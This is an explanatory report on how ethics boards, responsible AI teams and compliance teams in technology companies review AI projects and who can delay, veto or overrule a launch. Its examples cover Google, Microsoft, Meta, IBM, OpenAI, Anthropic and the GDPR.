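# Ethics review boards and compliance teams in technology companies: which can halt an AI project

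## What ethics boards and compliance teams are, and what counts as halting a project

Companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) products usually have two kinds of groups review them before release. Ethics boards and responsible AI teams judge a project against broad principles, such as fairness, that the company has mostly written itself. Compliance teams, often lawyers and privacy officers, check it against duties that a regulator or a court can enforce. Either review can end with someone telling the engineers to stop, but whether they do depends a good deal on how late the objection comes and who has the right to ignore it.

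### From idea to release

An AI product typically starts as a proposal from a product manager, who is responsible for what a product does and when it ships. Engineers then gather data, train or buy a model, test it, try it on a small group and release it more widely. Large companies do this all the time. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, an older account of the company's methods, defines a launch as any new code that makes an externally visible change to an application, and reports up to 70 launches in some weeks.

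Reviewers check a project at several points. At Google Cloud, which rents out computing services, engineers may start work on a major change only after each expert reviewer has approved the design. Google's *Getting Approval*, a guide for employees who want to publish code, describes a review near the end of a project. The engineer creates an entry in an internal launch tool, clicks "Request Review" beside each approver and answers their questions. The approvers look for legal, patent and privacy problems. If the release contains machine learning, someone also checks it against the AI Principles, Google's public list of ethical commitments. The engineer's own manager decides whether the project is okay to release, and the guide encourages managers to approve unless they have a good reason not to. An approval that a project must have before release is called a launch gate.

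Microsoft sorts projects by risk. Employees answer a few factual questions about a project, and software then assigns the requirements that fit it, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). A project gets a further "Sensitive Use" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

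Much of Meta's compliance review is now automated. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, describes a check of privacy, safety, security and legal requirements before every launch, in which AI usually does the first pass and human experts verify the result. This is an insider's account, since Protti heads the programme as Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, which draws on internal documents, describes the plan less favourably: the product team fills in a questionnaire, in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists risks and requirements, and then verifies for itself that it has met them. Two Meta engineers, Cohn-Gordon and Fonarov, write in *Privacy Review for Non-Maniacs* that there are about 500 requirements and that software now checks roughly half.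 Under such a system, a team usually gets a list of things to fix and is seldom refused outright.

Release can also happen in stages. Google's engineers switch a new feature on for a small share of users, watch what happens, and widen the group. If something goes wrong, they can often switch the feature off from their own servers, which makes some releases easy to withdraw. A company that has let the public download a model's files can't switch off the downloaded copies.

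### Who owns the decision

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, borrows a scheme from finance and aviation that helps show where all these people fit. The teams that build a product are also responsible for its risks, from the product's manager up to the executive in charge of technology or research. Risk and compliance staff advise, monitor and challenge the builders. Internal auditors are independent of both groups and tell the board of directors whether the arrangement works. Schuett found no sign in 2022 that the big technology companies had formally adopted the scheme, though their practices resembled it in places. He also reports the criticism that compliance staff may not realise they see only what the builders choose to show them.

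*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, which is broad enough to include quite different kinds of bodies.

An external advisory board consists of outsiders, often academics or campaigners, who work under a contract with the company. They are more independent than employees but usually know less about what happens inside the company. The contract can make their decisions binding, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring them is liability for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding power, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram.

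An internal ethics committee is made up of company employees, who typically serve alongside their main jobs. They can get information more easily than outsiders, but they have less protection when they press an unpopular objection, and senior management can disband the committee at any time.

Responsible AI teams do this work as their job. They test models, advise product groups and run the ethical side of the review. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, for example, handles the Sensitive Use cases. Compliance teams do the equivalent legal work. Meta's *Privacy progress update* describes a "product risk and compliance organisation" of dozens of teams, with privacy lawyers who advise during reviews.

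The board of directors is separate from an ethics board, though the shared word "board" causes confusion. Directors oversee the whole company and can replace its senior executives, so in principle they can stop any project. But many work part-time and depend on management for information. At Meta, a committee of independent directors meets at least quarterly to oversee privacy and product compliance. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders report regularly to a committee of its directors. Neither arrangement involves directors in ordinary launches.

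### Advising, delaying and vetoing

A group's name is a poor guide to its power, as two groups in Google's *Progress Report* (2026) show. The AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and members of the parent company's board of directors, makes recommendations on the long-term risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability). The Launch Review forum has a plainer name, but it has the power to approve model releases at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory.

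A reviewer with advisory power can recommend halting a project, but someone else decides. A reviewer with the power to delay can hold a launch while questions remain open, which may be enough to end a product with a fixed deadline. A veto is stronger because the project's owners cannot override it themselves and have to take the matter higher up, if the rules let them. Schuett and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule, that a company's directors could overturn an ethics board's decision if they reach the same voting majority as the board did.

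Some of the firmest controls on a project are routine checks, such as a licence review, which works much like a veto. Google's *License Review for Shipping Products* requires a review for the first launch of any compiled software and for every later release, because Google's lawyers need to know that its software respects the licences of any outside code in it.

Management grants these powers and can withdraw them. The Information reported, based on a company memo, that Meta's privacy teams would have less authority to delay launches, according to the financial news service TheFly. Ethics staff often have no such authority to begin with. The communication researcher Sanna Ali interviewed 25 technology workers, and Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) reports that some ethics teams had asked to delay a launch and the manager in charge had declined.

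The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors assessing a company to ask whether its compliance programme is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively". A compliance department that lacks power can therefore count against the company in a later court case.

### One invented project, two reviews

Suppose a company sells software for video meetings. A product manager proposes a feature that analyzes employees' faces through their webcams, infers whether each person is engaged, bored or stressed, and sends their managers a weekly score. This example is invented, but Google's reviewers have had to consider emotion recognition.

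The responsible AI team learns of the project through the intake questionnaire. Under criteria like Microsoft's, it would probably count as a sensitive use, since a low score could keep someone from being promoted. The team asks whether the company should build this at all. It wants studies of how reliably facial expressions reveal feelings, error rates for people of different ages, skin colours and disabilities, and an explanation of how managers would use the scores. It also wants to hear from the employees on camera, who are not the customer. Some of this evidence will not exist yet, and reasonable people will disagree about how accurate the system must be.

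Suppose the team finds the scores unreliable and recommends dropping the feature, but the vice-president in charge of the product disagrees. An ethics committee of senior staff reviews the dispute and sides with the team. The dispute then goes to the chief executive, who has a large customer waiting. The chief executive can overrule everyone below, and only the directors could reverse that decision. People outside the company might never learn about the dispute.

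The compliance lawyer instead asks in which countries employers will use the feature, what the software stores and for how long, and whether the law there treats a face scan as biometric data. She requests data-flow diagrams, draft contracts, the consent notice and the sales brochure, because a promise in a brochure can create a legal duty. European Union law bans most emotion inference at work, so she rejects the feature for customers there, however accurate it is. She may well approve it for some other countries, provided that employees get notice and the company deletes the footage after 30 days.

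The vice-president can press the compliance officer for a more lenient reading of the law, and this often has some effect. The chief executive can even ignore her and release the feature. But a regulator or judge then makes the final decision, and can order the company to pay or to withdraw the feature.

So the two reviews may well disagree. The lawyer would keep the feature out of Europe but allow it elsewhere with paperwork, while the responsible AI team would stop it everywhere if someone more senior agreed.

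### Grades of halt

In this report, a project is halted when a company cancels, delays or withdraws it, or keeps it out of a market or a use, because of a review or an order. Many projects end because of cost or poor results, and these don't count as halts. Halts also differ in how much they restrict a project.

| Grade | What the company does | The face-reading feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Ends the project | Nobody builds it |
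| Delay | Holds the release until a date or a condition | Launch waits four months for new accuracy tests |
| Conditions on use | Releases it with limits | Employees see their own scores; managers do not |
| Exclusion from a market | Sells it in some places only | European customers cannot buy it |
| Withdrawal after release | Takes back a product already in use | Engineers switch it off after a regulator's order |

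*Evaluation of Corp. Compliance Programs*, an older list of questions from the Justice Department, includes one about whether compliance concerns had led to deals being "stopped, modified, or more closely examined". Closer examination alone is not a halt. Modification is a halt only if it rules out a use that the team wanted, so rewording a label does not count.

The grades of halting overlap. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment of an advanced model if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, until its methods improve enough to do so. This is formally a delay, but it becomes a cancellation if the methods never improve enough. Some halts are also later reversed. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, mention that Uber suspended its vehicles in Tempe, Arizona, but then continued in Pittsburgh,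 and that Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, whose software screens job applicants, removed facial analysis and kept the rest of the product. Chappidi and Singh left cases like these out of their count of abandoned systems, which is defensible for their purpose but excludes most of the milder grades.

### Why nobody has a good count

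Microsoft reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews. Meta reports reviewing an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. These figures don't show how many projects were refused. When companies do mention refusals, they tend to be vague. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* repeats the company's claim that it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, a kind of claim that usually only the company can confirm.

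Chappidi and Singh looked for the missing cases in a public database of AI incidents and controversies and in a survey of practitioners. They found 91 entries, out of 2,109 in the database, in which an organisation had abandoned a system. In 77 of these, the organisation abandoned the system after deployment, when outsiders could already see the product. The survey's 28 usable responses yielded 12 abandoned projects, many of which had ended well before release, and 5 more that the respondents thought their employers should have abandoned.

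The reasons differed just as sharply. Ethical concerns figured in 81 of the 91 public cases but in only 3 of the 17 survey cases, where technical and data problems came up in 14. The survey is tiny and drew its respondents from professional networks, so the proportions mean little. But the direction is believable, because journalists find out about a system when it hurts or offends someone, while engineers remember the ones that never worked. Anyone who relies on public cases will see too many late, highly publicized stops and will probably overrate ethics as a cause.

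Other projects end before a reviewer sees them. Most of the practitioners in the survey reported no particular process for deciding whether to build something. The hypothetical product manager might mention the face-reading idea to a lawyer over lunch, see her react badly and never write the proposal. Compliance would have stopped the project, arguably in the most effective way, without leaving a record. Records can also be missing because a product shipped without the review that might have caught it. Google's launch engineers admit that colleagues sidestep a process they find too burdensome.

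Even when an organization publicly halts a project, the cause can be unclear. Critics of Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, objected that it spread misinformation. Chappidi and Singh note that when Stanford abandoned the model, the only factor the university's spokesperson discussed was the cost of maintaining it.

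## Arguments about which body should be able to stop more

Nobody has a good count of halted projects, so the disagreement over ethics boards and compliance teams is mostly about who has a reason to say no and what happens to a company that ignores them. By those measures, compliance teams look stronger, at least at first.

### Why a rule is easier to apply than a principle

In the face-reading example, the responsible AI team had to persuade the vice-president that the scores were unreliable and that this mattered more than a large sale. The lawyer only had to show that the customer was an employer in the European Union. Legislators had already debated the values involved, without a launch date approaching.

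*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices move past a set level. Exchanges choose that level while markets are calm so that nobody has to decide in a panic. An ethics board that first hears of a product in launch week has to decide under pressure, when a rival may be about to release something similar and the engineers have already spent a year on the work.

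A fixed trigger still requires some judgement, as Rosenbacke and colleagues admit, because someone has to decide whether a project meets it. The vice-president might question whether "engaged" is really an emotion, and rename the weekly figure an attention score. But this is a much narrower argument than one about whether employers should read faces at all.

Regulators can enforce the legal rules that a compliance team applies. A company that ignores its ethics board risks bad publicity and some resignations, but if it breaks the law it risks a fine, which may be large enough to change its decision before any regulator acts.

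### An invented launch and its expected fine

A hypothetical company with a turnover of €50 billion expects to gain €200 million from a product that breaks the law. The EU's AI Act caps fines for banned practices at 7% of turnover, which for this company would be €3.5 billion.

A launch stops being worthwhile once the expected fine exceeds the gain. If the gain is €200 million and the fine is €3.5 billion, the break-even chance of paying the fine is 200/3,500, or about 5.7%. A company that puts its chance of paying the full fine at 10% expects to lose €350 million to gain €200 million, so it should cancel. If the law instead caps the fine at €20 million, the company should launch even if it is certain to pay.

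| What the company loses if the regulator wins | Chance of losing that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| The full fine, €3.5 billion | 5.7% |
| A tenth of the full fine, €350 million | 57% |
| A capped fine, €20 million | None: the company still gains €180 million |
| The capped fine and the whole €200 million gain | 91% |

Regulators may charge less than the maximum fine, and the second row shows how much the result depends on what they charge. The last row covers the case where the regulator can also make the company give up what it earned. This helps only if the company is very likely to lose.

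The chance of punishment is just as uncertain. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal privacy regulator in the United States, averaged about ten privacy cases a year by its own count. Suppose a similar agency picks its ten cases a year at random from 1,000 companies with equally serious breaches. Each company then has a 1% chance of facing a case in a given year and about a 5% chance over five years, which is just below the break-even point, so the company launches the product.

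A fine based on turnover also deters some companies less than others. A company with a turnover of €1 billion and the same €200 million product would face a fine of at most €70 million, so it would go ahead.

The model's biggest simplification is to treat a company as one person calculating costs and benefits. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's launch may leave before the fine arrives, and so have less reason to stop the launch. Personal liability can have the opposite effect, since a compliance officer who could face a lawsuit might refuse a product at a level of risk that shareholders would accept. The model also leaves out reputation. A public breach can cost far more than the fine, but customers may also leave a company over something legal, so the omission doesn't clearly favour compliance.

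### What the law lets through

The first argument for ethical review is that some products aren't covered by any rule. *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (Sandler, Basl and Tiell, 2019), a guide from Northeastern University and the consultancy Accenture, calls legal compliance the minimum and argues that the law lags well behind what companies do with data. This is less true now that the EU has passed its AI Act, but the lawyer in the invented example still approved the face-reading feature for several countries.

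In *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022) describe a drugstore chain they worked for. It used AI to rank American neighbourhoods by predicted profit and recommend where to open and close shops. The system consistently recommended closures, and no openings, in areas with large minority and low-income populations. Senior managers intervened, although keeping those shops open meant losing money. Candelon and colleagues mention no law that required this, and a compliance team might well have approved the plan.

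Legislators can't list every harmful project in advance. Sandler and colleagues describe how American medical research dealt with this problem. After scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which researchers misled their subjects, regulators set out broad values and left committees, called institutional review boards, to apply them. Research under these rules cannot begin until a board approves it. The board makes an ethical judgement, but the law requires its approval. A legislature could in principle do the same for some AI products, which weakens the case for choosing between ethics and compliance.

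### Obeying the law on paper

Even where a law does cover a product, a company may satisfy it without changing much. Edelman (2016) gave the best-known account of how this happens in *Working Law*. She argued that so much inequality remained in American workplaces fifty years after the Civil Rights Act because employers had gradually shaped the meaning of the law that was supposed to restrain them.

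In Waldman's account, the statute bans discrimination without defining it, so personnel managers and company lawyers have to work out what it requires. They treat the task as avoiding lawsuits. They write policies, appoint diversity officers and set up complaint procedures, and other employers copy them. An employee with a grievance then goes to the company's own staff before going to a judge.

In *Meritor* (1986), the Supreme Court suggested that a well-designed grievance procedure could help protect an employer from a harassment claim, and in *Faragher* (1998) it established a formal defence along those lines. Judges at first only mentioned such procedures, then counted them as evidence, and eventually some treated their mere existence as proof that the employer had not discriminated. The result is symbolic compliance, in which procedures appear to obey a law but do not achieve its purpose.

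Waldman argues that privacy law is developing in the same way. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires privacy "by design and by default", but companies have little guidance on how to do this. The regulation also requires "unambiguous" consent for ordinary data and "explicit" consent for sensitive data, but does not explain the difference. Privacy staff settle such questions themselves, often years before a court considers them, and they have good reason to choose an answer their employer will accept.

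A compliance team can make an illegal launch more likely. In the invented launch, suppose the company puts its chance of the full fine at 8%. The expected fine is €280 million, so it should cancel. Instead it spends €1 million on an impact assessment, a training course and a review committee. These don't change the product, but they make the regulator more lenient, so the chance of the full fine falls to 4%. The expected fine drops to €140 million, and the company launches the product.

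Waldman relies on interviews, product demonstrations and industry literature, which can show that symbolic compliance exists but not how common it is. Bamberger and Mulligan's research, which *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018) takes as its starting point, is evidence against him. They found that privacy officers with real power were getting companies to build privacy into their products. Other scholars think the vague terms become clearer as regulators publish guidance and decide cases. *Working Law* also left open when symbolic procedures might work, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) raises that question for future research.

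Some laws are easier to satisfy on paper than others. In a review of Edelman's book, the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec identifies three conditions that favour symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of results, and professionals who interpret the law for the company. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour, for example, leaves much less room for interpretation than a duty to drive safely.

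The AI Act's ban on most emotion inference at work is fairly specific, but *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) describes other requirements in the Act as abstract enough for companies, auditors and regulators to negotiate their meaning. In a workshop reported in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), practitioners rated duties that help users or developers, such as human oversight and logging, as high-impact. They rated technical documentation, which they saw as mainly for auditors, as low-impact despite the work involved. If Edelman is right, the Act's flat bans should halt more projects than its documentation duties.

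None of this shows that an ethics board would do better. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) warns that responsible AI committees can also become a formality if they don't affect product decisions.

### The charge of ethics washing

Empty ethics procedures are usually called "ethics washing". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, summarises the charge as ethics becoming "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". On this view, a company gets most of the benefit of an ethics board from announcing it.

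In *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, Tafani makes the stronger accusation that the technology giants use AI ethics to avoid regulation. She argues that they present political problems as technical ones and offer abstract statements about injustices that would be expensive to correct. If she is right, ethics boards could reduce the total number of halted projects by delaying laws that would have stopped more. This is very hard to test, because nobody knows which laws would otherwise have passed. But the committee guide by Sandler and colleagues gives the suspicion some support, because it lists among the benefits of ethical review the chance for organisations to help shape good governance "rather than inviting strict oversight".

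Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics washing is on the rise but thinks some critics make the opposite mistake by equating ethics with company boards and public relations, and then dismissing moral philosophy along with them. For Bietti, ethics is a way to examine which policies are better, including whether a company should regulate itself at all. Tafani's complaint about injustice is itself a moral one. Bietti's argument is a good defence of ethics, but it gives less support to ethics boards.

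Boards have a better defence if they began in good faith and lost their influence later. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses the term "ethics suppression" for oversight that still exists formally but has little practical effect. This can happen when competition shortens the time for review, or when so many departments share responsibility that nobody can press an objection. Exposing a sham board might be useful, but a board that competition has weakened needs its powers protected. Frimpong compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using company documents, public statements and reports. Such sources can suggest that oversight lost influence, but they are poor evidence of whether a company was sincere at the start.

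### Giving an ethics board real power

If ethics boards stop too few projects because they lack authority, companies could give them more authority. Schuett and colleagues divide the design of a board into five choices: what it is responsible for, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and what resources it has. An external board with binding decisions would be the strongest version, but Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose one because it would reduce the company's power.

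Several of their suggestions would make a weaker board harder to ignore. The board could publish its decisions, so that the company would have to overrule it in public. The company could agree not to remove members because of what they decide, and could fund the board several years ahead through a trust, as Meta does for its Oversight Board. A board also needs its own contacts among the staff, since managers may withhold information or hide it in long documents.

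Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum or majority requirement can bias a board towards inaction. The effect of inaction depends on the default. If a launch needs the board's approval, failing to assemble a quorum delays it. If the launch goes ahead unless the board objects, failing to assemble a quorum allows it to proceed. For example, suppose a board of ten needs two-thirds of all its members, or seven votes, to halt a launch. If three members are absent, any one of the remaining seven can let the launch proceed by not voting to halt it.

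Sandler and colleagues don't recommend a particular form of committee. Its powers could range from a voluntary advisory role to halting a launch until the company has dealt with the problem, and they would keep the strongest powers for sensitive projects with wide effects. They pay more attention to the people who have to object. A company could forbid retaliation against members, keep individual votes anonymous and appoint someone from outside. It might also let a no vote from certain members override the others. Auditors could send the committee test cases to check that it works.

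Candelon and colleagues prefer a model borrowed from banking. Ideally, the chief risk officer, a senior executive responsible for the company's overall exposure to risk, would chair the AI review board and sign off on every AI project, and the board would have a veto. The board could also publish its recommendations and state whether the company had followed them. With the chief risk officer as chair, top management would hear the board's objections straight away. But a chief risk officer usually works under the same chief executive as the product's owner, so the security of the veto depends on the officer's relationship with the chief executive. Candelon and colleagues also claim, without giving evidence, that a stronger board is less likely to become a bottleneck. All three have ties to the consultancy BCG, and some of the companies they mention are or were its clients.

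Having one officer sign off on every project may not be practical either. At Microsoft's rate of nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews a year, that officer would have to complete about ten each working day. Sandler and colleagues suggest a quick check for routine projects and a full review for sensitive ones, which seems more realistic, provided that the product team doesn't have the final say on which projects are sensitive.

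Rosenbacke and colleagues also take banks as their model, but they look at the outside supervisor instead of the bank's own risk officer. The bank doesn't pay the supervisor, who follows a known series of steps that starts with questions, moves to orders, and can end with freezing a product. They propose a similar team inside each leading AI developer, paid from a fund that all the developers contribute to. The person who could stop a training run or a release would not report to the chief executive. A contract could create this arrangement, but they concede that a developer facing an expensive stop might withdraw from it, and that a lasting version would need legislation.

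### A test for any claimed power to stop

Formal power can still go unused. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore propose a test for any organisation that claims someone can say no. Its answer must contain four things:

- **A named decision owner.** This has to be a person with defined authority. A committee or a job title is not enough.
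- **A date.** The organisation states when the arrangement came into force, or when it will.
- **A number.** Outsiders must be able to measure it, for example how many decisions changed after a challenge.
- **A stop.** Someone has used it, or tested it while independent observers watched. Otherwise the organisation admits that neither has happened.

The answer "Our responsible AI committee can halt any launch" fails on every point. An invented answer that passes might read: "Since 1 March, Anna Keller has decided on all high-risk launches. She has considered 140, changed 22 after a challenge and stopped none. In June an outside auditor watched her halt a trial release." A company that has never stopped a real product can still pass if it admits this.

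Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number of stops as a score. A low number may mean that the reviewer approves everything, or that engineers know what she will refuse and no longer propose it. The researchers consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative.

The demand for a name is compatible with the anonymous votes that Sandler and colleagues suggest. Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep the names of objectors out of the public record but publish the name of anyone who overrode a warning. This would protect junior employees who object while making executives publicly answerable for going ahead.

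Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption. The test also can't show whether Keller stops the right products, or whether she is senior enough to refuse one that the chief executive wants. It is still useful for comparing the two kinds of review, because legal authority doesn't count towards passing. A compliance officer or an ethics board would fail if nobody had used or tested their veto.

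## What company charters and laws say each body may do

The test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose begins with a named person who has defined authority. Company charters, safety frameworks and laws are the obvious places to look for one. The important details for each body are what triggers a review, who decides, who can overrule the decision, and what happens if the company ignores it. Companies tend to be open about what triggers a review but vague about what happens if they ignore the decision. These documents record only formal powers, which may go unused.

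### Microsoft's two routes

Microsoft reviews sensitive products in one way and its most capable models in another.

Microsoft asks any employee who recognises a sensitive-use case, including sales staff, to report it for review through a central tool, according to its undated training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*. The report goes to a "Responsible AI Champ", a local colleague who knows the company's policies. The champ gathers the facts and looks for an earlier case that settles the matter. Harder cases go to a working group of experts, then to an advisory committee called Aether, and finally to the Senior Leadership Team, which decides on novel cases with a high impact.

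Formally, the experts only advise. But the training page describes one case, a request from a law enforcement agency, in which the working group itself decided which uses Microsoft would support. The group may therefore have more power in practice than its formal role gives it.

The structure has probably changed since then. According to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, Aether is one of the company's research groups, and the Office of Responsible AI reviews sensitive uses. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft describes what that office provides to product teams as guidance. If a vice-president rejected the guidance, the dispute would presumably go to senior leadership or to the Responsible AI Council, a group of corporate vice-presidents led by the company's president and its chief technology officer. The council holds its oversight meetings quarterly, too seldom to settle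 many disputes that arise in the week of a launch.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) distinguishes sensitive uses, which need a review, from "restricted uses", for which the Office of Responsible AI sets specific limits in advance. The office probably has more power when it sets these limits than when it reviews a product, because the limits apply before anyone has spent money on the idea.

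Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) applies to the most capable models. Staff score each model as low, medium, high or critical on several dangerous capabilities. For example, a model scores high on cyberattacks if it gives a low-to-medium-skilled attacker meaningful help in creating highly destructive ones. A model that scores high or critical needs further review and safeguards that lower its score to medium or low. The Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, then receive the test results and a recommendation, and make the final decision.

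The threshold therefore forces a review, but executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough and approve the claim that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Internal auditors and the board of directors oversee the process. Outside experts may help with the tests but have no vote on the release.

### IBM and Google

IBM's ethics board has gained formal power over time. Ganapini (2021), who was working with an IBM research team at the time, reports in *Responsible Use of Technology* that the company first planned a board to "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" its AI work. IBM (2024) described the board's mission as "governance and decision-making" in a review of its first five years.

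Each IBM business unit has a "focal point", an employee who looks out for ethical problems. In *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, Reed reports that focal points handle low-risk cases themselves and send higher-risk ones to the board. IBM also keeps a list of uses that need the board's approval, so the board can block the launch of anything on the list. Reed writes for IBM's website and relies on a case study by the research firm Gartner, so this is a second-hand account.

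A Policy Advisory Committee of senior leaders oversees IBM's ethics board. The board's co-chairs wrote in a 2023 company article that the committee helps decide how much risk IBM will accept. The committee could presumably reverse the board's refusal of a project.

It is less clear that the board refuses many projects. The five-year review describes assessments that end in "appropriate guardrails" and gives no example of a rejected project. On IBM's website, the current co-chairs of the board, now called the Responsible Technology Board, compare governance to a car's brakes, which "aren't there to stop us" but let the company drive faster. IBM's *Governance and Enablement Officer* (2026), a job advertisement, is for a role writing guidance for high-risk uses that will "accelerate review and approvals". The advertisement is weak evidence of how the board votes, but it mentions a Board Charter,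 which would presumably state who can overrule whom.

Google divides the authority to decide among the approvers in its launch tool, the engineer's manager and, for Google DeepMind's models, the Launch Review forum. Under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which covers severe risks, a model that reaches a critical level of dangerous capability may generally be released only after an internal governance body has accepted a safety case. A safety case is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A team turned down by any of these reviewers would presumably appeal to more senior management.

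### OpenAI's advisers, chief executive and safety committee

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks of a new model and recommends safeguards. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Altman may reject the group's recommendation, so its power is only advisory.

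His decision is not final, however. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public mission alongside its shareholders' interests. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all its directors. As part of this restructuring, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. The memorandum gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee authority to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a model's release.

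The committee may block a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Altman therefore cannot override the veto himself by pointing out that the model passed every test. But a release appears to go ahead unless the committee intervenes, so learning of a problem too late has the same effect as approving the release.

Its independence is also open to question, because many of the foundation's directors sit on the commercial company's board too. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has taken some steps to limit this overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

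Few ethics boards have the kind of outside support that OpenAI's committee has. If OpenAI ignored the committee, it would be breaking a commitment to a public official, who could presumably go to court.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has given an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, power over board seats but not over products. The Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. The founders control the other three seats because they hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

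This arrangement does not give the trustees a vote on a model. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, left the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The prospectus for the company's stock market listing in November 2026 doesn't make clear who has the final say. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the directors.

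Suppose the trustees believe a model due out next week is dangerous. They would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to instruct or dismiss the chief executive. If one of the trust's four directors sided with the founders' three, the trustees would lose the vote four to three. They could remove that director afterwards, but by then the model would probably be public.

The trust is better suited to slower disagreements, such as whether the company is drifting away from its mission. It is also hard to abolish, because changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. But the trust depends heavily on its trustees, and the founders helped choose the first of them. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Even when directors have a clear right to dismiss a chief executive, the dismissal may not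 hold under pressure. OpenAI's directors removed Altman in November 2023, and he returned four days later.

### How the safety frameworks scored on governance

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve AI developers using 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion and recorded supporting quotations and their reasons. The governance criteria covered decision-making, internal challenge, audits, oversight by directors, risk culture and transparency.

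The median company scored 20% on governance. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 75%, the score a company would get if it copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion.

| | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| All criteria | 18% | 54% |

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The gap between the median and the ceiling was widest in governance. One explanation Stelling and colleagues offer is that governance can draw on other industries, while some methods for measuring AI risks don't exist yet. If so, the low governance scores are harder to excuse, because a company can write down who can stop a release without a scientific breakthrough.

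Many of the frameworks leave this out. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 25% each. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

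These percentages measure written commitments, so a company would score well even if it ignored its excellent framework, and badly if its strict procedure was unpublished. The grading also involved judgement, and the ideal came from an earlier paper by Siméon Campos and colleagues. Campos co-wrote the assessment too, so it partly applies its authors' own view of good risk management. The finding about vague wording depends least on that view, since anyone can check it against the frameworks.

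### What the GDPR lets regulators and privacy officers do

Laws tend to be more definite about the consequences of ignoring a decision. Suppose the video-meeting company gives up on reading faces in Europe and instead builds a tool that needs no camera. The tool scores employees on how much they speak in meetings and how quickly they answer messages, and managers use the scores when deciding promotions. The company plans to try it first on its own staff in Dublin.

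Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to do an impact assessment before processing personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The article specifically includes systematic automated evaluations that lead to significant decisions about people, so the promotion scores require an assessment. The company has to describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to employees and explain how it will reduce them.

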